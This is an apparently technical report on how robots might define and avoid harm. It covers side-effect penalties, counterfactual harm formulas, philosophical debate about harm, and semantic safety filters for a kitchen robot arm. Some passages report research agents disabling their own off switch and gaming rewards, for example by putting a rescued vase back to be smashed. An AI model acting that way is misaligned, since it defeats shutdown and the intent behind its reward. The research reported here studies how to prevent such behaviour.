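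The wording of the goal also matters. If the order is "make an omelette", the plan that consumes the least uses one egg, even when two people are waiting for breakfast. When there are two resources, min-consume provides no way to decide whether saving an egg is worth using more butter.

### Penalties for changes that nobody listed

Dont-disturb rules protect only what somebody thought to list. By 2016, researchers were proposing penalties for unwanted changes, or side effects, in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalised an agent for losing the ability to bring about other states of the world. Their measure, relative reachability, is

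*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0)

The sum covers all *N* possible states *s*. *R*(*s*) is how easily the agent can reach *s* from the current state, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1. *R*₀(*s*) is the same measure from the baseline, the state chosen for comparison. The agent loses reward in proportion to *d*.

Suppose the laptop either works or is ruined and the cup is either at the sink or on the table, so the kitchen has four possible states. A state counts as 1 if the arm can reach it at all. While the laptop works, the arm can reach all four. Once the laptop is ruined, the arm can no longer reach the two states with a working laptop, so *d* = 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the cup to the table gives *d* = 0, because the arm can move it back.

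Nobody had to write a rule about the laptop, but the model still had to include the difference between a working laptop and a ruined one. The robot can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them. However, a large enough reward for delivering water would also outweigh the penalty for ruining the laptop.

Krakovna and colleagues showed in small simulated grid worlds that the choice of baseline caused problems. In one world, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. With a baseline in which the agent had never acted, it left the sushi alone. But in another world, that baseline led the agent to rescue a vase from a belt, collect its reward, and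 then put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been without the rescue. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both incentives. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect methods still often use inaction as their baseline.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) developed a more general measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. As few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects in one of their simulated worlds. They penalised gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes more able to pursue most goals. The version that learned by trial and error still disabled the switch, because the shutdown came too long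 after the action for a one-step comparison to register the action's full effect.

These methods are far from usable on the kitchen arm. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure is impractical to compute beyond such simple worlds. If an arm has seven joints and each can take 100 positions, the model has 10¹⁴ combinations to cover before it includes any objects.

Both methods also measure what the agent itself can still do, which may differ from what people can do. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where it can still reach the object but shorter agents cannot. In one of their simulations, a truck leaked oil that blocked the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts unnecessarily and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. A plan that minimised such changes made 13 and still blocked all three goals.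 A plan designed to preserve the goals blocked only one, but it took 38 seconds to compute, against half a second for the ordinary plan, and somebody had to list the goals in advance.

Recent work has applied these ideas to software agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the other goals in Turner and colleagues' penalty with scores from separate evaluators, and adjust the penalty's weight automatically to keep violations near a chosen rate. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that did favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In cases designed as traps, the penalty reduced the share of favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests that the agents granted, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

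Other researchers have returned to something like Weld and Etzioni's descriptions of actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports recent arguments that a software tool's interface should state its effects. The maker of a file-deletion tool can state them fairly completely, but the maker of a robot arm cannot do so for "carry the cup", because the effects depend on what is on the counter.

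## Harm defined by what would otherwise have happened

A rule against wetting the laptop protects it whether or not anyone still wants it. The counterfactual comparative account of harm starts instead with the people affected. On this account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states the account for events in general, so a falling branch can harm someone too.

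This definition covers losses that injury limits and lists of forbidden changes leave out. A scald, a ruined laptop and a missed call from a doctor all count if they leave a person worse off. It also separates what the robot caused from what would have happened anyway. If the laptop's hard drive fails while the robot's arm is carrying a cup past it, the loss doesn't count as harm by the robot, because the drive would have failed without the arm there.

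### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. It requires a causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on others. Some of the inputs are background factors that nobody observes, such as a patient's genes or the exact path of a person's elbow. Once these are fixed, the equations give one outcome for each possible action. An analyst can therefore infer the likely background factors from what happened, change the action in the model, and compute what would have happened instead. The harm is

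*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*Y*ₐ̄ = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

where the sum covers every outcome *y*\* that the default action could have had.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | The action the agent took |
| *ā* | The default action, with which the formula compares *a* |
| *x* | Circumstances that the action cannot affect |
| *y* | The outcome that occurred |
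| *P*(*Y*ₐ̄ = *y*\* \| *a*, *x*, *y*) | The probability, given everything that happened, that the default action would have led to *y*\* |
| *U* | Utility, a number for how good the result is for the person |
| max(0, …) | Counts a difference only if the default action would have been better |

Suppose the kitchen arm carries the cup over the laptop and spills the water, ruining the laptop. A working laptop is worth 1 to its owner and a ruined one 0, and the default action is to carry the cup around the laptop. If the model gives a 95% probability that the laptop would have survived the detour, the harm is 0.95. To get the expected harm before acting, the planner averages the harm *h* over the possible outcomes of the action *a*. With a 2% chance of a spill, and no harm if the water stays in the cup, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019.

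The default action can be something other than doing nothing. Richens and colleagues point out that a drug trial usually compares a treatment with a placebo, while a negligence case compares a doctor's decision with standard practice. They give no general method for choosing the default and leave that choice to whoever is assessing the harm.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. With no treatment as the default action, the results for 100 patients are:

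| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |

Treatment 1 never makes a patient worse off. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, 10 of whom would have survived the disease, assuming the allergy is unrelated to a patient's resistance to the disease. The expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

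A trial that counts recoveries and deaths would give identical figures for the two treatments. It could not provide the figures in the last two rows, because no patient can both take a treatment and go without it. From the trial results alone, the number who die but would have lived untreated could be anything from 0 to 20 for either treatment. To tell the treatments apart, we have to know how they work, in this case that treatment 1 fails harmlessly and treatment 2 triggers an allergy.

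### Weighing harm against benefit

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility,

*V* = *U* − *λh*

where *λ* is the agent's aversion to harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ*, so any positive *λ* favours treatment 1. In effect, the agent accepts one unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + *λ* units of benefit.

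The harm term is a penalty, not a constraint, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A larger *λ* makes this harder but can also lead to more deaths. If treatment 1 were unavailable and *λ* were above 3, the agent would leave everyone untreated, which scores 0.5, and 50 patients in 100 would die instead of 20.

In less extreme cases, a little caution can sacrifice little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trials. Compared with the dose that gave the largest average improvement, a lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the improvement by only 2%.

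Some statisticians doubt that harm should count separately. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a dispute about this in medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule, which is to treat whenever treatment raises the average recovery rate. This amounts to setting *λ* to 0. One argument for the rule is that a patient who doesn't know about the allergy has the same 80% chance of recovery with either treatment. Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to patients whom the treatment kills.

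### Agents that score only what happens

Richens and colleagues prove that training an agent with a well-chosen score cannot replace a causal model in every environment. Their theorem covers any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, which includes the rewards in ordinary machine learning. It assumes that, for the default action and at least two others, the person's utility depends on the outcome and not just on the action. For any such score, there is some change in the environment after which an agent that maximises the score can cause needless harm, even if it is retrained in the new environment. Harm is needless if another action would have had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

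The proof uses pairs of environments with the same outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. Suppose the designers subtract points whenever a patient dies after treatment 2, so the agent chooses treatment 1. In another hospital, each treatment has the same recovery rate as in the first, but treatment 1 kills some patients who would have lived, while the patients who die after treatment 2 would have died anyway. The scores are also the same, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

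The theorem proves that such an environment exists, but not that a robot is likely to encounter one. It also depends on the counterfactual definition of harm. Still, it means no one can guarantee that a trained score will avoid needless harm in every environment.

General caution is no substitute either. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variability never makes the trade, however strong the penalty. It either resizes the investment or cancels it, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never cancels, and it makes the trade if it is averse enough to harm.

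### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a rival definition. In place of a default action they use a default utility, *d*, a level of well-being that serves as the standard. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than *d*.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

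The default utility is meant to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. In a standard philosophical example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple counterfactual test counts this as harm, which seems wrong. If *d* is Robin's utility without the clubs, the outcome is no worse than *d* and there is no harm. Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no harm, by making "keep the clubs" the default action.

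Defaults vary with custom. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a diner who leaves none harms the waiter, whereas in much of Europe the same act may harm nobody. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it lets people see exactly what they disagree about.

Changing the default can also reverse a decision. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can either stay on a medication that keeps them stable or have surgery that will probably cure them but may kill them. Surgery has the lower expected harm if the default is full health, but medication has the lower expected harm if the patient has become used to life on it and the default is that level of health.

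The second condition relies on Halpern's theory of actual causation. The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without the act. Halpern's version lets the analyst hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the act. This matters most when an act prevents something else from happening.

### The car that swerves into a fence

A self-driving car detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. Its driver, Bob, may need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the other car and injured him much more severely. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to Bob being uninjured, 0.5 to the injury from the fence and 0 to the severe injury.

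If the default action is to do nothing, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he could have, and the default action is to alert him, the harm is 0.5.

Under the rival definition, the car harmed Bob if the default utility is 1. Beckers and colleagues suppose that the car had not swerved, but hold fixed the fact that it never hit the stationary car. Bob would then have been unhurt, so swerving caused his injury. They also say that an act *strictly* harms someone only if the alternative would not actually have left that person even worse off. If the only alternative was to do nothing, swerving did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can say that the car harmed him but was justified. If the car could have alerted Bob and this would have worked, the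 harm is strict.

No definition based only on causal equations and utilities can match people's judgements in every case of this kind. Richens and colleagues compare two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead because it is the only way to save him from being tortured to death. The two stories have identical causal equations, but many people would judge that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues conclude that people have different kinds of harm in mind, judging the theft by its direct effect and the shooting by its total effect.

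### Preemption

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces a result that another cause would otherwise have produced. In Bradley's example, which Beckers and colleagues analyse, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

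Beckers and colleagues solve this by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues use a similar method called path-specific harm. The analyst blocks some of the routes by which the act affects the outcome, such as its effect on a second thief's behaviour, and measures the harm through the rest. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to get the desired answer.

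Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts too many things as harm. They describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If the analyst keeps fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier would have lived had the officer gone in. The officer therefore counts as having harmed him, although no choice by the officer could have saved him. The example is a strong objection to letting the analyst keep any fact fixed. But Richens and colleagues also need somebody to judge which routes matter, because path-specific harm with the first sharpshooter's route blocked would blame the officer too.

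The two definitions also give different figures for harm in the disease case. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and set the default utility at recovery. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 1, treatment 2 would have saved 16, so treatment 1 harms 16. Treatment 2 harms all 20 patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed later. On the same assumptions, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46 of the 50 who die, because at least one treatment would have saved them.

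Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is not to treat, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. That is true, but the harm-penalised utility also counts recoveries, so an agent using it would withhold treatment 2 only if *λ* were above 3. The objection is much more serious for a robot whose only rule is to cause no harm.

### A laptop that was about to get wet anyway

In the kitchen, the person reaching for the salt is about to knock a jug of water over the laptop. A second before that happens, the arm spills its cup on the keyboard. The person jumps back, the jug stays upright, and the arm's water ruins the laptop. Let *S* be 1 if the arm spills, *J* be 1 if the jug falls and *R* be 1 if the laptop is ruined. The causal model is

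*J* = 1 − *S*  and  *R* = max(*S*, *J*)

and the owner's utility is 1 − *R*. The verdict depends on the definition and its default:

| Definition | Default | Comparison | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | The arm goes around the laptop | The jug ruins the laptop | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues | The arm moves the laptop to safety first | The laptop survives | 1 |
| Richens and colleagues, path-specific | The arm goes around, and the jug stays upright | The laptop survives | 1 |
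| Beckers and colleagues | A working laptop (*d* = 1) | The laptop survives if the jug stays upright | 1 |
| Beckers and colleagues | A ruined laptop (*d* = 0) | Not needed, because the owner is no worse off than *d* | 0 |

A default utility of 0 might suit a laptop that nobody could have expected to survive, but most owners would probably insist on 1. The utilities can also change. If the owner was about to soak an old laptop for a photograph, a wet laptop may be worth as much to them as a dry one, and there would be no harm under either definition.

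These choices affect how the arm behaves before any accident. Suppose the planner predicts a 70% chance that the jug will fall if the arm goes around. Compared with that default, a certain spill has an expected harm of only 0.3, so the planner has less reason to be careful. If the prediction is wrong, the arm will take risks with a laptop that would otherwise have stayed dry. Path-specific harm removes this danger because it does not reduce the harm attributed to the arm by the damage somebody else might have done.

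A default utility also has a weakness, which Richens and colleagues show with an example of theft. Alice steals money from Bob, and a sympathetic colleague then gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so if his original wealth is the default, Alice does not count as having harmed him. Likewise, if a neighbour replaced the ruined laptop the same day, the arm would not count as having harmed the laptop's owner.

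### The case for giving up the concept of harm

Problems like these led the philosopher Ben Bradley to argue in 2012 that moral theory should replace the concept of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble", with less problematic ones. According to *Harm* (de Villiers-Botha, 2018), Bradley considered the counterfactual comparative account the most plausible one available, but thought that omission (the golf clubs) and preemption were fatal to it. No rival account had won much support.

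Hanna defended the account against both problems. De Villiers-Botha argues that the defence fails and that both problems have the same root. Beckers and colleagues are more optimistic, because philosophers had long known that preemption was a problem for theories of causation, and causal models could already handle it. People can still disagree about the default under their solution, but it is at least clear what they disagree about.

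Other replies challenge Bradley's conclusion directly. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) argues that neither the claim that the concept of harm is defective nor the claim that harm is morally insignificant makes a good case for scepticism. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* also argues that Bradley's scepticism is ill-founded.

Philosophers have kept looking for a better baseline. Daniel Immerman proposed comparing an act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the person. This correctly counts it as harm when an attacker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes but would otherwise have sprayed both. Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the proposal fails when an agent does several things at once, as robots constantly do. Suppose the arm spills the cup with its hand while its elbow is holding the jug upright. If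 the arm had done nothing, the jug would have fallen, so the spill appears harmless under Immerman's proposal. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a baseline in the past, much as Weld and Etzioni compared the world with its starting state.

Alastair Norcross denies that it is ever a basic moral fact that an act harmed someone. On his view, an act can only be worse for someone than a particular alternative, and the context of a conversation determines which alternative people have in mind. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) objects that people need a definite answer about whether an act is harmful to avoid harming others, and that courts need one too. It also points out that, on Norcross's view, someone could truthfully call an act harmful one day although it was not harmful. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross accepts that some implications are strange,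 but says a radically different approach was bound to have them.

In 2026, Zhou's survey *What Harm Means* still found significant disagreement about what counts as harm. Engineers can avoid part of this dispute, because a program has to specify its comparison anyway. Norcross's view describes fairly well what the formula of Richens and colleagues does. But engineers can't drop the word "harm" altogether. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for its AI Act, and a company that has to comply with such a law needs to know what the word means.

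### What a controller would need

To apply either definition, a controller needs a causal model, a default, and a utility for each person its actions could affect. Its sensors alone cannot supply these.

Sensors can't record what would have happened if the arm had acted differently, but repeated trials can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the arm chooses its route at random, and the laptop gets wet on 1% of detours and 2% of trips over it. Then between 1% and 2% of trips over the laptop ruin it when the detour would have spared it. Richens and colleagues show that a planner can safely use the upper limit in place of the true harm. This makes the planner more cautious than necessary, since the upper limit for both treatments of the disease is 20%, even though one of them is harmless. Records from ordinary operation are less reliable than random trials. If the arm went over the laptop only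 when the kitchen was empty, its records would make that route look safer than it is.

A simulator can do better, because an engineer can rerun the same scene with the same background factors and a different action. The result is only as accurate as the simulation of the water, jug and person. The person is probably the hardest to simulate, and the judgment about the spilled cup depended on how someone's elbow would have moved a second later.

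Outsiders would also struggle to check a causal model a robot had learned for itself. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer who sees only an agent's actions and their results can place the agent's own estimate of harm within a range but cannot determine it exactly. This holds even if the agent perfectly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed.

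Even a correct model may be slow to use. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues show that, in the worst case, computing harm under their definition probably takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 30 variables, the analyst could hold more than a billion different combinations of them fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small, and the simpler but-for test is much faster. But the motor loop has very little time, so a planner would have to do this work in advance and pass down a result, such as a no-go zone.

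A sensor could not measure the default. A camera in a restaurant could record how often diners tip, but not whether the waiter is entitled to a tip. If people in a home often leave drinks beside the laptop, a robot that learned its default from their behaviour might infer that the owner doesn't mind the risk of a spill.

Using utilities also requires deciding whose assessment to use. Beckers and colleagues mention a parent who refuses to buy a child ice cream, where the parent's view of what is good for the child may be a better guide than the child's. The laptop's owner might not be in the room, and the arm's cameras and joint sensors would give the same readings whether the laptop held the only copy of a thesis or was a spare the owner meant to recycle.

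## How a controller can represent objects and what they are worth

Brunke and colleagues built a safety filter for a robot arm carrying water near a laptop. The filter gets its no-go zones from camera images, with help from a language model. It represents an object's identity fairly well but hardly represents its value.

### From camera images to no-go zones

The system prepares its constraints in five steps:

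1. A depth camera, which records distance as well as colour, takes 50 to 200 images of the scene from different positions.
2. One neural network divides each image into segments. Another turns each segment into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. Software then matches the segments across images and merges them into one cloud of 3D points per object.
3. The software compares each object's numbers with those for every name in ScanNet200, a fixed list of indoor object types, and gives the object the closest name.
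4. A language model, GPT-4o, receives a description of the scene, the object in the gripper and the name of one other object. It answers whether a particular relation between the two would be unsafe. For a cup of water and a laptop, the result is (laptop, above).
5. Software turns each unsafe relation into a smooth shape in space, which the gripper must stay out of.

In the fourth step, the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, a single request for the whole list found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of its answers were right. Asking about each relation separately found 99%, and 60% of the answers were right. The rest were unnecessary constraints. These are probably better than missing ones, since an unnecessary zone makes the robot take a detour, while a missing zone could let it damage a laptop.

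The shapes are superquadrics, a family that runs from ellipsoids to boxes with rounded corners. In a simple case, with the object at the centre and half-widths *a*, *b* and *c*, the formula is

*g* = |*x*/*a*|ⁿ + |*y*/*b*|ⁿ + |*z*/*c*|ⁿ

Inside the shape *g* is less than 1, and outside it is more than 1, so *h* = *g* − 1 can serve as the barrier function. The exponent *n* sets how square the shape is. A point level with the centre and 90% of the way to the laptop's edge in both horizontal directions is over a corner of the keyboard. With *n* = 2, *g* at that point is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, so the filter would let the cup pass over the corner. With *n* = 10, *g* is about 0.70, so the filter would keep the cup away from it.

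To make the space above the laptop off-limits, the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits one pillar-like shape around both sets. If the laptop is open, the software fits separate shapes for the keyboard and the screen, because one shape around both would block too much of the counter.

### Three kinds of semantic constraint

A semantic constraint limits motion according to what the objects are. The pillar above the laptop is a spatial constraint, and the system can express 12 such relations, including "under" and "around". A behavioural constraint makes the arm approach certain objects more slowly. A pose constraint limits how far the hand may turn, so that a full cup stays upright.

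For the behavioural constraint, the language model returns "caution" or "no caution" for each object. If it returns "caution", the filter makes *h* fall more slowly than the normal limit allows. In a demonstration with a cup of water and some books, Brunke and colleagues used d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*h*² as the normal limit and d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*h*²/4 as the cautious one.

Suppose the laptop's zone is an ellipsoid that extends 20 centimetres to each side of its centre, and the cup approaches from the side at the height of the centre. When the cup is 10 centimetres from the zone's edge, *h* = (0.3/0.2)² − 1 = 1.25. The normal limit then allows about 10 centimetres per second, and the cautious limit about 2.6.

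These speeds also depend on the size of the object, because *h* is based on a ratio rather than a distance. If a phone's zone extended only 5 centimetres to each side, the same two formulas would allow 53 and 13 centimetres per second at the same distance from the edge. The arm could then approach a phone marked for caution faster than a laptop with no such mark. An engineer can correct this by adjusting the limit for each object, but the setting alone does not measure how much the object matters.

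Brunke and colleagues softened the pose constraint into a penalty so that the filter's optimisation problem would be less likely to have no solution. The filter strictly forbids the arm from carrying the cup over the laptop but only penalises tipping the cup beside it, though either could ruin the laptop.

### Tests on a real arm

Brunke and colleagues tested the semantic filter on a remotely controlled Franka arm, using 40 recorded movements that covered eight combinations of scene and held object. When the arm held a cup of water near a laptop and books, it broke a constraint 59% of the time without a filter, 42% of the time with a filter that prevented only collisions, and never with the semantic filter. The arm also broke no constraints in the other seven combinations when it used the semantic filter.

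The researchers also ran the filter in a kitchen with learned control programs, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. The filter did not slow people down in a small trial of moving bottles, where they completed 132 transfers an hour with it and 120 without it.

The zeros show that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but not that the list of constraints was complete, because the system generated that list itself.

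The tests were also easier than working in a home would be. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the arm moved it, and the team supplied the shapes of the held objects in advance. The filter ran 45 times a second, so a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel about a centimetre between checks. That is fast enough for a stationary laptop, but the person reaching for the salt would need a map that updates as they move, and Brunke and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work.

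### Five kinds of value

The filter receives each of the laptop's shapes as 11 numbers: two for squareness, three for size, and six for position and orientation. It also receives a caution setting. It does not receive the magnitude of a possible harm, the laptop's owner, or whether anyone could replace the laptop. A new laptop and a broken one of the same size, in the same pose, would produce the same numbers.

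This is good enough for many rules. Keeping water away from every laptop is a sensible default, and the robot doesn't have to estimate what each laptop is worth. The missing information matters when the arm can't respect every zone at once, when the harm doesn't depend on position, or when the label is too coarse.

"Worth" also covers several different things, which a robot would have to store in different ways.

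| Kind of value | Example | How software could store it | Where the information could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A new laptop | The cost of a replacement | Recognising the model, or a receipt |
| Irreplaceability | The only copy of a thesis | Whether a copy exists, and how long a replacement would take | Usually only the owner |
| Ownership | A housemate's mug | The person who can give permission | Watching who uses it, or asking |
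| Dependence | An inhaler | Who needs it, when, and how close it has to be | The person or a carer |
| Sentiment | A gift from a dead relative | A rank, or a ban on touching it | Only the person who cares about it |

An object's price often doesn't reflect how much it matters to people. An inhaler is cheap and easy to replace next week, but someone may need it tonight. A child's drawing has no price, and it may belong to the parent who keeps it or to the child who has forgotten it.

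Price is the only one of the five that a robot can estimate from camera images, and only roughly. *PersONAL* (2025), a benchmark for robots that serve particular people, notes that pretrained models do not directly encode local facts such as who owns an object. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) sorts personal knowledge about objects into ownership, preference, history (such as a graduation gift from a grandmother) and groups. These categories are meant to help a robot find the object somebody asks for. To protect that object, the robot also needs other facts, such as what would damage it and whether the loss would be permanent.

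### Four hard cases

A laptop that holds the only copy of a thesis gets the same label as a spare one. The filter will keep water away from both, so the thesis is usually safe. But if the person's arm forces the robot to carry the water over one laptop or the other, the filter treats the two paths as equal. The laptop's value can also change without any visible sign. Once the owner backs up the thesis, the laptop is worth roughly its price again.

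A handwritten manuscript would probably be labeled "paper", and no single rule for paper suits both a manuscript and a shopping list. If the language model classifies holding water above paper as safe, the manuscript has no protection. If it classifies this as unsafe, every flyer and shopping list on the counter gets its own keep-out pillar, and the arm may have no route left. The label is even more dangerous when the robot is tidying up, because people throw most paper away.

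The medicine bottle poses a different problem, because the arm could harm its owner without damaging the bottle. Suppose its label is "bottle" and the arm moves it to a high shelf to make room for the cup. Nothing breaks or spills, and no forbidden relation occurs, but the person cannot reach their evening dose. To prevent this, the robot would need a condition on where the bottle ends up, such as "within this person's reach by eight o'clock", which a zone around the bottle would not express. Such a condition is closer to Weld and Etzioni's restore rules than to a barrier function, and the planner would have to enforce it.

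The last case is an old laptop in the recycling bin. Its label is still "laptop", so the filter builds a pillar over the bin and prevents the arm from emptying a half-full cup into it. A rule that anything in a bin is worthless would fix this, but it would also leave a phone unprotected if somebody knocked it into the bin by accident. An object's location is evidence about whether people still want it, but the robot may need to ask.

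Showing the model a picture instead of a label would help with some of these cases. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, criticise Brunke and colleagues' approach because the language model has only object labels to work from. Their system gives a vision-language model an image of the scene and the task. The model can reject the task or return hazards in a fixed format, such as (cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above). Software turns each hazard into a region that the whole cup must avoid, as well as the gripper.

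In simulation, this system carried a cup past a laptop safely in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for a version that gave the model a written description of the scene. On a real arm, it succeeded in all five runs. With a sharp enough image, a model might detect the handwriting on the manuscript or the pharmacy's sticker on the bottle. The image still would not show whether the manuscript has a backup, and the model's format has no entry for how bad the hazard would be.

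### Rules in ordinary language

An owner can tell the robot what matters when the camera can't reveal it. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built a filter for wheeled robots that accepts instructions such as "be quiet around the bed". A language model converts each instruction into a template that specifies the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. Camera software then finds the object, and the filter adjusts the robot's movements to comply.

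The model filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulated homes and gardens, the robot obeyed the instructions in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of rule. It reached its goal safely less often, and in only 60% of runs when the instructions were vague, such as "be extra careful near stairs". The simulated robot had perfect sensor readings, but a real robot in a cluttered office also obeyed an order not to go under a standing desk.

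The buffer distance gives the owner a crude way to express value. "Stay half a metre from the notebook" would set it to 0.5. But the template stores only the word "notebook", which covers every notebook in the house. It also doesn't record who gave the instruction, so the robot would have no basis for deciding whether a guest may cancel it. Feng and colleagues leave robot arms, fragile objects and user preferences to later work.

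Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, used neither the template nor the map. They trained a neural network to score each proposed action against a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". If the score is too low, the filter looks for the nearest action that passes. They tested it in simulation on 50 scenes per task. One version received the true positions of the objects, and another received only camera images, the sentence and the state of the robot's joints.

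| Task and measure | No filter | True positions | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: runs completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: right blocks grasped | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: right blocks grasped | 0% | 94% | 64% |

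Relying on cameras instead of true positions made little difference to safety in two of the four tasks and a large difference in the other two. The comparison does not isolate the effect of vision, because the version with true positions also received the rule as a code instead of a sentence it had to interpret. In the wiping task, separate filters for each object had collisions in 18% of runs with true positions and 58% with cameras.

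Even when given true positions, the general filter hit forbidden objects in nearly half the runs in two tasks, so bad vision explains only part of the problem. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter offers no guarantees. It did respond to the rule's wording, touching permitted objects far more often than forbidden ones. But when the controller headed straight for a forbidden object in the block-moving task, the collision rate was 26% with familiar objects and 52% with new ones. Households contain many objects that were not in the training data, and the unusual ones are often the ones people care about.

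Brunke and colleagues' map is also easier to correct than the learned filter. An engineer can find the laptop's entry in the map and change it. The filter has no such entry, because it represents the laptop only as a pattern in the network's internal numbers.

### Putting a number on the risk

Several recent systems replace the simple choice between safe and unsafe with a graded risk. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, get theirs from the distances that people keep. They filmed one person moving objects around other objects in seven short videos, and combined the distances with a language model's ratings of how risky each pair of objects is. In its basic form, the safety score for a pair at distance *d* is

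*v* = *P*(distance below *d*, given safe handling) × *P*(safe)

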